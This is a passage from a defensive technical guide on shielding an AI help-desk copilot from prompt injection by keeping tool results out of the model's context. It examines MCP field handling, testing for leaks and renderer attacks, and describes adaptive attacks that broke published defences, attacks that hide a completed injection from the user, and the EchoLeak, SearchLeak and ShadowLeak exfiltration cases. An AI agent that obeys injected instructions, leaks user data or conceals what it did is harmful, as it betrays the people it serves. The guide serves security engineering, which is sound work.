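Keeping results from the model makes a copilot less useful, so a developer might prefer to let the model read the tickets and stop injections another way. Many defences of this kind did well in their inventors' tests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most of those tests were too easy. The tests often used a fixed list of known attacks, whereas a real attacker learns how the defence works and adapts.

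Nasr and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, each with a method suited to it. Ten of the defences are meant to stop prompt injection, and the other two are meant to stop users from extracting harmful content. In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed texts, tried them on the defended system, scored the results and used the best ones to produce new texts. In some experiments a language model suggested the changes, and in others the researchers trained a model to write better attacks. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

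| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | uses delimiters to separate trusted from untrusted text | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| StruQ | trains the model on examples of attacks | succeeded in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
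| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | screen text with a separate classifier | above 90% |
| PIGuard | screens text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | succeeded in every case tested |
| MELON | runs the model again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

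Fixed lists of attacks had succeeded far less often. On AgentDojo, a common test in which agents handle simulated email, banking and travel tasks, their success rate was as low as 1 per cent against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2 per cent success rate against their defence on the same test. People were even better than the automated search at finding attacks. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while at least one human participant succeeded in every scenario.

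These numbers can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues did not test them all in the same way. They also gave their attackers advantages that an outsider with a contact form would lack, including a lot of computing power and, for the classifiers, the exact score each attempt received. They still consider classifiers worth having, because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks. But many successful injections look like ordinary office text, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many honest customers.

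All 12 defences leave the attacker's text where a model can read it. The attacker's search can then improve its candidates because the model reacts differently to different texts. If the host sends the model a constant acknowledgement instead, the model reacts the same way, on average, to every candidate. The candidates' scores then differ only by chance, so earlier attempts provide no information for improving later ones.

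### Whether models are becoming robust enough

The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke were mostly add-ons to models from 2025 or earlier. Developers have since worked hard on the models themselves, and there is a reasonable case that the problem is shrinking. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. In July, Willison (2026) quoted Boris Cherny of Anthropic calling Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet". *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card for those later models, lists a further improvement against indirect injection.

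TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports figures that OpenAI published in an August 2026 update. When the attack was in the user's message, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 0.05 per cent of the time. When it was in material that an agent read, such as an email or a tool's response, attacks succeeded on average 3.77 per cent of the time against Sol, 3.32 per cent against the Terra version and 2.94 per cent against Luna. GPT-6 Astra followed in September. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on its system card, the new model is more robust against injections, an area in which Sol had been much worse than Anthropic's models.

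The tests have also become more demanding. OpenAI generated the direct attacks with a model it had trained to find weaknesses, which partly answers the complaint about fixed lists. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) organised a large public competition in indirect prompt injection, and their co-authors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government institutes in the UK and the US.

A supporter of this argument could add that an injection also has to get past the copilot's other safeguards. The model might follow the instructions in the planted ticket, but the host could still block email to addresses outside the company. Human support workers also fall for tricks, and companies manage that risk without forbidding them to read tickets. On this view, the benefits of a copilot that can read and compare tickets outweigh an occasional failure.

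The main objection is that an attacker can try more than once, since a contact form accepts any number of tickets. If each attempt independently had a 2.94 per cent chance of success, 24 attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one success, and 100 attempts would give a 95 per cent chance. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, an attacker would need about 700 attempts for an even chance. OpenAI's percentages describe its own test environments rather than the odds of a break-in, and real attempts are not independent, since a text that fails once will often fail again. But if the copilot runs on a model that anyone can use, the attacker can practise in private and submit only the ticket that works.

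A test also cannot show that no injected text would succeed. Nasr and colleagues say that an experiment can at most fail to break a defence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly says of its alignment tests, which look for misbehaviour by the model itself, that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

An occasional failure would be easier to accept if the user noticed it and could correct it. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, examined whether that happens, using 2,087 successful attacks on four models. They divided the attacks into overt ones, which the agent mentions in its final answer, and covert ones, which it does not. In 71 per cent of the overt cases, the agent answered immediately after doing the attacker's task, so it reported what it had just done. In 68 per cent of the covert cases, it returned to the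 user's task first, and its answer was about that.

An attacker can deliberately hide a successful injection from the user. Lee and colleagues designed an attack that directs the agent back to the user's request once it has carried out the attacker's. Across 949 pairings of a user task with an attacker task, it raised the share of attacks that both succeeded and stayed hidden by 4 to 12 percentage points over the best earlier method, depending on the model. It also outperformed the other attacks under all five defences they tested. The models included Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the rates may be different for newer models. Returning to the user's request probably still helps hide an attack, because a worker who asked for a ticket summary and received a good one has no reason to look at the list of sent emails.

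Direct rendering can fail too. A host that lets results leak into the context might be less safe than a robust model, particularly if the developer, trusting the guarantee, has given the copilot powerful tools and no other safeguards. But developers can test for leaks, whereas they have no comparable way to search a model for a sentence it would obey. They can put a made-up word in a test ticket, use the copilot for a day and search every context it produced for that word. If the word turns up, they have found a bug that they can fix.

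## Which parts of a tool result reach the model, and when

Direct rendering works only if the host sends the model nothing from the result except an acknowledgement. A developer who writes the whole copilot controls this. But many developers write only a tool, and perhaps a display for its results, to run inside another company's application, such as ChatGPT, Claude or VS Code. The protection then depends on which parts of a result that application passes to its model. Applications treat identical results differently, and the draft rules changed during 2026.

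### The fields of an MCP result

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) calls a program that provides tools a server. When the help desk's server returns today's tickets, it can put data in three fields:

```json
{
  "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "40 tickets displayed" }],
  "structuredContent": { "tickets": ["... 40 records, one of them planted ..."] },
  "_meta": { "viewId": "a81f" }
}
```

The `content` field is a list of items such as text, images and links to files. `structuredContent` holds JSON, which must match the tool's output schema if the developer has declared one. `_meta` holds extra information for software, such as a timestamp or an identifier.

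The Model Context Protocol's specification of tools has no rule about which fields a host may send to the model. It lists helping language models parse the returned data as one benefit of output schemas, so models were evidently meant to read some of that data. A developer could still easily mistake this example for direct rendering, because the acknowledgement and the tickets are in separate fields.

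The specification also recommends that a tool returning structured data include the same JSON as text in `content`, so that older hosts can use it. In the Model Context Protocol's weather example, the temperature, conditions and humidity therefore appear twice. A ticket server that followed this advice would put all 40 descriptions into `content`, the field that hosts most commonly pass on. Because this is only a recommendation, a server may write something shorter instead. In the protocol's user-list example, the text is a summary of the two users found, but it still includes their names and email addresses, which the users may have typed themselves.

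Each item in `content` can also carry an optional audience annotation, which marks it as meant for the user, the assistant or both. The annotation helps a host decide how to use the item, but the specification does not require the host to withhold anything because of it. A developer can therefore rely on a "user" annotation to keep the tickets from the model only if they know that the host filters on it.

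### Conflicting rules about structured data

OpenAI's *Reference*, for developers who build interfaces that appear inside ChatGPT, lists `content` and `structuredContent` as visible to both the model and the interface, while only the interface receives `_meta`. OpenAI's guide *Build an MCP server* also describes `structuredContent` as data the model can inspect and use in later calls. It adds that `_meta` is no substitute for authorisation or secure storage, since hiding data from the model does not hide it from people.

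In one of OpenAI's examples, a tool returns a list of zoo animals along with the text "Here are 10 animals." That sentence would make a good acknowledgement, but the animals' names are in `structuredContent`, which also goes to the model. A help-desk developer who copied the example would send the planted ticket to the model. To keep the tickets from ChatGPT's model, the developer would have to put them only in `_meta`.

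MCP Apps, an extension to the protocol, lets a server supply an interactive interface, such as a sortable table, which the host displays in a sandboxed frame. The extension started with a different rule. *SEP-1865* (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025), which proposed it, described `structuredContent` as data for the interface that is "not added to model context". OpenAI tells developers to start with the MCP Apps specification, but its documentation contradicts the proposal on this point.

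The extension's documentation then changed. A March 2026 draft of Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Patterns* had a table showing that `structuredContent` does not reach the model, with a warning that some hosts include more of the result than the specification requires. In a June draft, the table entry was "Only when content is empty". The draft attributed this to a guideline in the core protocol, but the core specification contains no such guideline. In May, the protocol's maintainers deferred SEP-2200, a proposal that would have clarified the matter, according to a bug report by Beno (2026), *MCP tool results containing only structuredContent are silently dropped*. By August, the published version of *MCP Apps Patterns* had no such table.

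Other official pages don't settle whether the model reads `structuredContent`. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview* describes `content` as text for the model's context and `structuredContent` as data for the interface, but doesn't rule out that the model reads both. The Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after the protocol, tells developers that the model "may or may not see" `structuredContent`, and that a host hides it when `content` is also present.

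Under the June rule, if a developer leaves `content` empty so that the model receives nothing, the host finds no text and passes the 40 tickets to the model instead. The host withholds the tickets only if the server supplies an acknowledgement.

The wording of the acknowledgement also needs care. *MCP Apps Patterns* gives a good example for a chart, where the acknowledgement is a fixed sentence saying that the user can already see the chart and that the model should not describe its contents. But in the guide's document viewer example, the acknowledgement includes the document's title, which an outsider may have written.

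### What 19 open-source hosts send

In June 2026, the survey *Structured Content vs Content* examined the source code that handles tool results in 19 open-source client implementations, each at a fixed version. In MCP's terms, a client is the part of the host that talks to a server. The 19 implementations come from 18 projects, because Microsoft's Agent Framework handles results differently in Python and in .NET.

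The table applies the survey's findings to the ticket example, with the acknowledgement in `content` and the tickets in `structuredContent`.

| What the host sends to the model | Implementations | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| `content` only | 10 | the acknowledgement |
| `structuredContent` if there is any, otherwise `content` | 4 | the tickets |
| both fields | 4 | the acknowledgement and the tickets |
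| both fields if both have data, otherwise whichever has data | 1 | the acknowledgement and the tickets |

The planted ticket would reach the model in nine of the 19. If the server also copied the tickets into `content` as text, as the protocol recommends, the planted ticket would reach the model in all 19.

VS Code with Copilot Chat is one of the four that prefer `structuredContent`. It converts the structured data to text, sends that to the model and discards the text in `content`. In the help-desk example, it would discard the acknowledgement and send the model the 40 tickets. VS Code has a separate path for running Claude agents, which forwards both fields.

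Some other hosts also have more than one path by which tool results can reach the model. In ordinary conversation, the agent goose sends its model only `content`, and goose's *5 tips building mcp apps* (2026) accordingly describes `structuredContent` as "hidden from the model context". But when the model writes code to call its tools, goose gives that code `structuredContent` in preference to `content`. The model could then read a ticket by printing it while checking the code.

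An earlier version of the survey *What MCP clients actually do with tool results* recommended putting a short summary in `content` and the full data in `structuredContent`, and stated that no type of client would then send the model the full dataset. The survey's findings contradict this, since nine implementations send the model `structuredContent` whenever it has data. The layout avoids sending the same data twice, but a developer who relied on it as a defence would be wrong about almost half of the hosts surveyed.

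The survey did not track `_meta`. Several of the hosts that send both fields do so by converting the entire result to text, without handling fields individually. These hosts presumably send `_meta` too, unless an earlier step removes it. Developers should therefore test whether `_meta` reaches the model, even though OpenAI's documentation treats it as hidden.

The survey covered only open-source software, so it left out ChatGPT and the Claude apps, which Beno tested from the outside in August 2026. Beno's server put a different random string in each field and included a request for the model to report every string it could see. A model that repeats a random string must have received it.

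Claude Code, the Claude desktop app and the ChatGPT desktop app passed `structuredContent` to the model and gave it priority over `content` when both had data. This is the reverse of the June rule. Cursor, a code editor, passed only `content`, so its model received an empty result when that field was empty. Beno's test used ordinary tool results, and a host might handle results with an attached interface differently. But developers of such interfaces have also complained that several hosts pass `structuredContent` to the model.

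### What servers put in each field

Many servers never use the separate fields. In a companion survey, also called *Structured Content vs Content*, the same author read the code of 22 popular open-source servers. Eight send their data only as JSON text in `content`, and ten send it only as prose, Markdown or another readable format. Three fill both `content` and `structuredContent`. The last, from the database company Supabase, declares an output schema in its code but removes it before sending, so its data also arrives only as text in `content`.

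A host that connects to these servers cannot rely on forwarding `content` and hiding the rest. GitHub's server, for example, returns everything as JSON text in `content`, and anyone with a GitHub account can write an issue on a public project. To show such results directly to the user, the host would have to withhold `content` from the model and send its own acknowledgement instead. The host could parse the JSON and draw a table. This would be harder for the ten servers that return readable text, because their data has no named fields, but the host could still display the text unchanged.

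Of the three servers that fill both fields, Desktop Commander comes closest to the layout that direct rendering needs. It puts only a text summary in `content` and puts the file and preview data for its display in `structuredContent`. Apify's server instead copies all its structured data into `content`, as the protocol recommends.

Hosts that cannot display interfaces also use the text in `content`. Salomon and colleagues require tools to return meaningful `content` even when an interface is available. If a host cannot show the table, "40 tickets displayed" is false and the user gets no ticket information. Their proposal lets a server check what the host supports and offer different tools to different hosts. A help desk that wants a guarantee could offer its ticket list only to hosts that can display the table.

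### Hosts that lose the hidden field

Putting the tickets in `_meta` works only if the host delivers `_meta` to the interface, and in 2026 developers reported that two major hosts did not.

In April, a developer reported in the Cursor forum thread *MCP Apps* that Cursor removed `_meta` from results before passing them to the interface, while Claude Desktop and VS Code delivered it correctly from the same server. A Cursor employee reproduced the problem. Other developers later reported the same fault, one of whom still saw it in version 3.27.12, and the thread contained no fix as of 1 December 2026.

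The ChatGPT report, *ChatGPT MCP Apps bridge drops custom _meta*, described a similar fault, in which the standard message that carries a result to the interface arrived without its custom `_meta`. The text in `content` had also changed from a short acknowledgement to a JSON copy of `structuredContent`. OpenAI replied that it was tracking such reports, but the thread had no fix as of May. Developers found they could still read `_meta` through an object that exists only in ChatGPT, which OpenAI's *Reference* now documents as containing the full result. An interface written only to the shared standard would not use that object.

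The missing field leaves the user with an empty table but does not expose the model to anything. The quickest fix, moving the tickets into `structuredContent`, is dangerous because many hosts send that field to the model. One developer in the ChatGPT thread had to move required data there. The developer who first reported the Cursor fault said that interface data in `structuredContent` had confused the models that received it.

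A safer fix is to leave the tickets out of the original result. The server returns an acknowledgement, and the interface fetches the tickets with a second tool. MCP Apps lets a server mark a tool as callable only by the interface, and the host must then leave it off the model's list of tools. *MCP Apps Patterns* recommends such tools for loading large files without putting them in the model's context. In Cursor, however, a developer found that the second tool worked only if it was also on the model's list. The model could then call it and would receive the tickets as an ordinary result.

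### Framework settings

Developers who build their own host often use a framework, a library that runs the tool loop. Several frameworks have settings that resemble direct rendering.

| Setting | What it does | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `return_direct` in LangChain and LlamaIndex | ends the turn and returns the tool's output as the answer | saves a model call |
| `tool_use_behavior` in the OpenAI Agents SDK | can end the run after the first tool call, or after a call to a named tool | saves a model call |
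| `skip_summarization` in Google's Agent Development Kit | stops the model from summarising the tool's response | saves a model call |
| Artifacts in LangChain | attach data to a tool message without including it in the text for the model | gives data to later code without filling the context |
| Response settings in Microsoft Copilot Studio | can send a fixed message or a card after a tool runs, instead of a generated reply | controls what the user receives |
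| Variables in Microsoft's FIDES | store untrusted results and give the model a reference | security |

FIDES is the only one of these designed to stop prompt injection. The others mainly make a copilot faster, cheaper or more predictable, so their developers had no reason to block every way a result could get back to the model.

With the `return_direct` setting, the agent gives the ticket tool's output to the user without calling the model again, so the planted ticket cannot affect that turn. But the framework also keeps the output as a message in the conversation. If the host sends the saved messages with the worker's next question, the model reads all 40 tickets. The settings in OpenAI's and Google's frameworks have the same limitation when the host continues a saved session.

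Parallel tool calls can also expose a result to the model. A model can call several tools in one step, for instance to fetch the ticket list and the company's opening hours. In version 1 of LangChain, the standard agent stops only if every tool it ran in that step has `return_direct`. If the opening-hours tool lacks the setting, the agent calls the model again with both results in its context. LlamaIndex's agent workflow stops if any tool with the setting has succeeded, and returns the first such result. The model does not read the tickets in that turn, but the user might not see the opening hours. If the ticket tool fails, LlamaIndex does not treat its output as the final answer, and the error can go to the model.

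LangChain's artifacts are closer to direct rendering. A tool returns two values, such as the text "40 tickets displayed" and the 40 records. LangChain sends the text to the model and keeps the records as an artifact on the same message, where the host's code can read them. According to the client survey, the LangChain project deepagents sends MCP `content` to the model and stores `structuredContent` as an artifact. Keeping the data in an artifact also protects later turns, provided that no other code copies the whole message, artifact included, into a prompt.

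Frameworks can have very different defaults for the same result. Agno's *Structured Content* describes how that framework passes `structuredContent` to the model as the tool's output and keeps the original object for other code. According to the client survey, Google's Agent Development Kit for Python sends the model the entire result. A developer who uses either framework with MCP therefore cannot assume that putting the tickets in `structuredContent` keeps them out of the context. In Copilot Studio, choosing a card as the reply determines what the user sees, but the developer still has to find out whether the model that plans the next step also reads the tool's outputs.

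### How displayed data gets back to the model

Even if the host hides the tickets from the model at first, they can still reach it later. Each route needs its own precaution, because different code usually handles each one.

Stored chat history is the most direct route to the model. According to OpenAI's *Reference*, `content` and `structuredContent` appear in ChatGPT's conversation transcript, while `_meta` does not. The interface can also save its own state, such as which row the worker has selected. OpenAI offers a format for this with separate `modelContent` and `privateContent` parts. If a developer saved the visible rows in `modelContent` to restore the table after a reload, the model could read them on the next turn.

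In a copilot with its own host, the developer can store the tickets outside the conversation and put only a reference in the chat history. When the worker scrolls back, the renderer uses the reference to fetch the tickets again. OpenAI similarly advised developers affected by the missing `_meta` to keep a small, meaningless key in `structuredContent` and have the interface rebuild its state from that key. Any feature that reads the history then gets the key instead of the tickets.

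Tool data can reach the model through error messages, which the protocol's specification recommends sending to the model so that it can correct its request and try again. These errors appear as text in `content`, the same field that carries ordinary answers. The specification's example, an error about a departure date that must be in the future, is harmless. But a ticket tool's error, like a charting error, may quote the value that caused it, so the host needs to replace the text with a fixed message such as "The ticket list could not be loaded".

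Under MCP Apps, the interface can update the model's context, and the host should include that update in future turns. The interface can also send a message to the chat, which the host should add to the conversation with its role preserved. In the proposal that role is "user", so the model may receive text from the interface as if the user had typed it. The host may ask for the user's consent first but does not have to.

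*MCP Apps Patterns* presents both mechanisms as useful features. In one example, an interface gives the model a list of every item in a shopping cart. In another, the interface puts a full transcript into the model's context and then sends a message asking for the key points. A "Summarise" button on each row of a ticket table could work the same way. If the worker presses it on the planted ticket, the host delivers the outsider's instruction to a model that can send email.

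These updates can also arrive later than the developer expects. A bug report about ChatGPT, *MCP App updateModelContext silently dropped for live-rendered iframes (works after page refresh)*, describes an interface that sent an update and received a success message, but the model did not get the update until after a page refresh. A developer who tested only the first visit would have concluded that nothing from the interface reached the model.

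Developers can easily overlook that conversation summaries and memory involve further model calls. Many hosts ask a model to condense conversations that become too long. If the transcript still contains the tickets, the summarising model reads the planted one, and its summary might state that the worker wants a customer's record sent to an outside address. The main model then reads that claim as part of its own conversation history, with no sign that it came from a ticket. A memory feature can also save the claim in notes, which the host may include in conversations that start weeks later. The host should therefore leave displayed results out of whatever it gives to these features, as well as out of the main model's context.

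A host might also give the model screenshots, for instance so it can help with what is on the screen. The model can then read the table from the screenshot, even though no field of the result contains it. A host that uses direct rendering would have to cover the table in screenshots or turn them off while the table is visible.

The user's copying and pasting is harder to control. The host cannot stop a worker from selecting a ticket's description and asking the copilot what it means. But since the host displayed the tickets, it could compare each new message with the ones on the screen. If a long passage matched, the host could warn the worker or disable the email tool for that conversation. This check would miss a passage that the worker retyped, shortened or pasted into a different application.

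### Testing with a planted string

A developer who controls the host can put a made-up word in a test ticket and then search the requests to the model for it. This can reveal leaks by any of these routes except screenshots. The method resembles Beno's, but the developer does not have to ask the model what it received.

1. Create a test ticket with a different random string in each field that an outsider can write, such as `zq7f41kd` in the description and another in the sender's name. A match then identifies the field that leaked. Strings made only of letters and digits survive JSON and web-address encoding unchanged.
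2. Record every request to every model at the last point before it leaves the host. Include the requests that write conversation titles, summaries and memories, since separate code often builds them.
3. Ask the copilot for the ticket list and check that the strings appear in the table. If they do not, their absence from the requests proves nothing.
4. Try each route for re-entry. Ask an unrelated question, reload the page, reopen the conversation the next day, press every button in the table and make the ticket tool fail on the test ticket. Request two tools at once, continue the conversation until the host condenses it, and start a new one if the copilot has a memory.
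5. Search the recorded requests for the strings. Any match from these steps is a leak.
6. Finally, paste one of the strings into the chat and search again. This time there should be a match. If there is none, the recording is missing some requests.

The search will not find a string inside a screenshot, or in a file that the host has encoded as base64, a common way of turning files into text. A model might also leave out the random string when it summarises a ticket. The request to that model would still contain the string, so the recording has to cover every model, not only the one that answers the user.

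Some model providers offer to call MCP servers on the developer's behalf. The tickets then go from the server to the provider's model without passing through the host, so none of their text appears in the host's outgoing requests. The developer would have to examine the provider's record of the tool call, or avoid provider-side calls for any tool whose results the model should not read.

In a closed application such as ChatGPT, the developer cannot record the requests and has to ask the model which strings it can see, as Beno did. If the model repeats a string, the application has leaked it, but the model may also have received strings it doesn't repeat. Beno therefore reran the Cursor test with three models and again after restarting the editor. The screen is not a reliable guide either, because Cursor's chat window displayed the full structured result, including its random string, although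 the model apparently never received it.

A framework update can change which fields reach the model even if nobody edits the copilot's own code. Developers can guard against this by automating the test and running it before every release.

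## What attacker-written data can do on the screen

With direct rendering, the planted ticket goes to the renderer and the worker instead of the model. A renderer interprets some characters as formatting, links or even programs, and an outsider who can write in the description field can exploit this.

### How renderers interpret text

A browser draws pages from HTML, in which angle brackets enclose instructions such as "start a table row" or "load this image". If the host pastes a ticket's description straight into the page's HTML, the browser follows any instructions the outsider put there, which may include a script, a program that runs inside the page. Web developers call this cross-site scripting. A reliable remedy is for the renderer to escape the text, replacing each character that has a special meaning in HTML with a code for displaying that character. The outsider's angle brackets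 then appear on the screen as angle brackets. Most modern web frameworks escape text by default, so the flaw tends to appear where a developer has turned this off, perhaps to show customers' bold type and bullet points.

A link whose address begins with `javascript:` can run code when the worker clicks it, even if the renderer has escaped every character correctly. So the renderer also has to check that each address begins with an accepted prefix such as `https:`.

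Chat windows usually interpret Markdown as well, a simple notation for headings, links and images in which models write their answers. A developer who reuses the chat window's Markdown component to display tickets lets outsiders use the same notation:

```markdown
My parcel never arrived.
![](https://images.example/ticket-4127.png)
[Help-desk login](https://login.example)
```

The second line makes the browser fetch an image from the outsider's server as soon as the ticket appears. The third line appears as "Help-desk login" but leads wherever the outsider chose. The safest renderer shows all three lines exactly as the outsider typed them. Zscaler's *Output Sanitization* describes a milder treatment that the security company applies to tool results from its own products. It removes all HTML tags, replaces each image with its text description and writes each link's address next to its label.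 Zscaler does this to protect models that read the results, but the same changes would also protect a display.

An outsider can hide a sentence in a description by writing it in characters that have no visible shape. When the worker pastes the description into the chat, the sentence goes to the model without the worker seeing it. Other characters, which languages such as Arabic and Hebrew sometimes need, reverse the direction of the text. If one of these is placed after "invoice" in the name of an attachment called `invoicefdp.exe`, the screen shows "invoiceexe.pdf", and the program looks like a document.

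Zscaler removes invisible and direction-changing characters. This is reasonable for descriptions of security rules, but some help-desk customers need these characters. Persian spelling uses an invisible character to keep certain letters from joining, and another joins the symbols that make up many emoji. Such a help desk could keep the characters and mark unexpected ones with a visible symbol. It could also isolate each field with HTML's `bdi` element, so that a change of text direction in one field cannot affect the text beside it. Zscaler's software leaves field names alone because the machine defines them, but a host that displays a customer's spreadsheet has to clean the column headings too.

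Some copilots, especially those for programmers, run in a terminal, a window that displays only text. There, an invisible "escape" character begins a command to the window. Such commands can change colours, move the cursor or clear the screen, and in some terminals they can also write to the clipboard. A planted ticket could use them to overwrite the row above, so that the worker sees a false status for someone else's ticket. The host can prevent this by replacing control characters with visible codes, including the carriage return, which moves the cursor back to the start of the line and lets later text cover earlier text. Zscaler keeps carriage returns because legitimate descriptions can run over several lines, but a terminal display cannot safely keep them.

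The same ticket may pass through more than one renderer. If the worker exports the table and opens it in a spreadsheet program, the program may treat a description that begins with an equals sign as a formula. The export code therefore needs its own escaping, even if the web page already displays the text safely.

### What can leak when no model writes the output

If the renderer does load remote images, the browser requests `ticket-4127.png` from the outsider's server when the worker opens the list. The outsider learns that someone displayed ticket 4127, when they did so, and from which IP address. Marketing emails track readers in the same way, which is why many email programs block remote images. But the image's URL cannot contain customer C-2093's record, because the outsider wrote the URL before anyone opened the ticket, without knowing what is in the record, and no model is there to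 look the record up and add it.

An image address can also point to a page in the help-desk system, and the browser may request that page with the worker's login. In well-built software, such a request never closes a ticket or changes a record, but a developer should not assume that every internal system is well built.

A script could do much more damage. If it runs in the host's own page, it can read everything displayed there, including the other 39 tickets and any customer record from earlier in the chat. It can then try to send that data out. It could also type a message into the chat box and send it. The model would then receive the outsider's words as the worker's request, even though the host never passed the model a tool result.

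Unescaped text can be dangerous even if the page blocks scripts. An outsider could end a description with an image tag that has a quotation mark before the address but none after it. The browser then treats everything up to the next matching quotation mark as part of the address, so the address may include the text of the next ticket. Chrome blocks the most common form of this trick, but escaping the description prevents it in every browser.

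A developer can also cause a leak without any script or model. Suppose the help desk serves online shops, and each ticket has a link to the shop's order page. The template takes the shop's address from the ticket and adds the customer's email address and account number from the customer record, so that the right order opens. An outsider fills in the contact form as customer C-2093 and gives their own server as the shop's address. When the worker clicks the link, it sends C-2093's details to the outsider. If the template loaded a picture in the same way, the outsider would get the details without a click. The template should add private fields only to addresses that the company itself has stored.

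### EchoLeak and other leaks through model-written output

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) shows how much more can leak when a model writes what the browser displays. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the flaw, which the security firm Aim found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email and put it in the model's context alongside internal documents. The email contained instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in the context and put it in the address of an image. The browser requested the image to display the answer, and the information went out with the request without the employee having to click anything.

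Anything in the model's context could have leaked. Ravia lists the chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched from the organisation's emails and files, and details such as user names. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no affected customers.

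The attacker did not need to know what secrets the organisation had, because the model found them and wrote them into the address. If Copilot had shown the email directly, with remote images turned on, the attacker would have learned only when and where someone had displayed it.

In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) used published accounts to examine why Microsoft's defences failed. A classifier let the email through because the instructions in it seemed to be addressed to the employee. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed a less common Markdown notation in which the address is written separately from the link. The page also had a content security policy, a browser-enforced list of the sites from which it could load images and other material. The list excluded the attacker's server but included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it was given.

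Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public in June. Reddy and Gujral add that Copilot now removes embedded images and links in the less common notation from outside content before the model reads it. A renderer can avoid the filter's mistake by parsing the Markdown before checking destinations, because parsing turns every notation into the same kind of link.

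Willison (2025), commenting on Ravia's report, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which a clickable link carried data from the user's inbox in invisible characters. Microsoft fixed it in July 2024. Amazon stopped rendering links in its Q for Business assistant in response to a leak.

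Microsoft does not expect to stop every injection, so it also blocks known ways for data to leak. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak through Markdown images, the company blocked that route deterministically, so the block does not depend on a model's judgement. It took similar steps against certain untrusted links. Where it cannot sufficiently block a risk, it relies on the user's consent. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it.

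Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes another leak in the same product, made public that June. The attack began when an employee clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft site. The link contained a search query that told Copilot to find an email and put its title, which might include a login code, in an image address. Microsoft's software made the finished answer harmless, but the browser had already loaded the image while the answer was still arriving. This time, Bing was the approved site that passed the request on to the attacker. Microsoft has since patched the flaw.

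Direct rendering would not have kept SearchLeak's instructions from the model, because they arrived as the user's own request. But the model would not have seen the email, so it could not have written the email's title into a web address. A host that uses the Dual LLM pattern can undo this protection if it fills in variables such as `$VAR1` inside web addresses, because the model can then leak an email it has never read. The host should fill in these variables only in ordinary text.

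Controls on the screen do not stop data from leaving by another route. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes ShadowLeak, in which hidden instructions in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent collect data from a Gmail inbox and send it to the attacker by visiting a URL that contained it. The request came from the agent's servers, so no setting in the user's browser could have blocked it.

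### Text aimed at the worker

Even if the renderer escapes everything correctly, the planted ticket can contain the sentence "This ticket is locked for security reasons. Call 555-0142 to restore access." A worker who calls the number reaches the outsider. Help desks have always received messages like this, but a copilot shows the text in the same window as its own answers, perhaps under the words "Here are the tickets you asked for". If the ticket's card shows the description in large type without naming the sender, the description can look like a system notice. The outsider can also add warning emoji, or enough blank lines to make the message seem to be outside the card. Limiting the height of each description prevents the blank-line trick.

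Willison warned in 2023 that an attacker who can no longer use links or images can still try to persuade the user. He was especially worried because language models are best at producing convincing language. With direct rendering, no model writes text for the attacker while the worker is using the copilot. The attacker can still use a model to write the ticket beforehand, but the wording is then fixed and cannot refer to the current conversation. The ticket also contains no private data for the worker to pass on, so an outsider who wants a customer's phone number has to persuade the worker to look it up and send it.

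Willison is generally sceptical of using AI to catch injections, but he thought a model that warns users about suspicious requests to copy and paste might be useful. He argued that it could err on the side of warning, because an unnecessary warning does little harm. A help desk using this idea would need a quarantined model that can return only "warn" or "don't warn". As with approval boxes, workers could start ignoring the warnings if they see too many.

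Hosts can make it clearer where a display comes from. According to Model Context Protocol's *Design Guidelines* for developers of embedded interfaces, the host typically shows a title bar and names the server that provided the interface. The guidelines forbid interfaces from imitating chat messages, the host's text box, system notifications or permission dialogs. But these rules apply to the developer who builds the ticket table, and an outsider who writes a ticket has no reason to follow them. The host's label names only the server, so "Help Desk" above the table is accurate but may lead the worker to trust a sentence that a stranger wrote. A label beside each description, such as "Sent through the public contact form, sender not verified", would be more useful.

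Product designers have reasons to make the boundary between an embedded interface and the chat less obvious. Salomon and colleagues advise hosts to mark the interface's edges clearly because it can display misleading content. Anthropic, however, tells developers that their interfaces should "feel native", and its theming guide explains how to let the chat's background show through. Claude on the web shows these interfaces without a border unless the developer asks for one. A consistent design looks better, but it makes it harder for users to see where the copilot's own words end.

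Reddy and Gujral recommend telling users when an answer includes outside content, and they list user studies of such labels as future work. A label may well make a worker more careful the first time, but it is easy to stop noticing one that appears on all 40 rows.

### Rules for displaying outsiders' text
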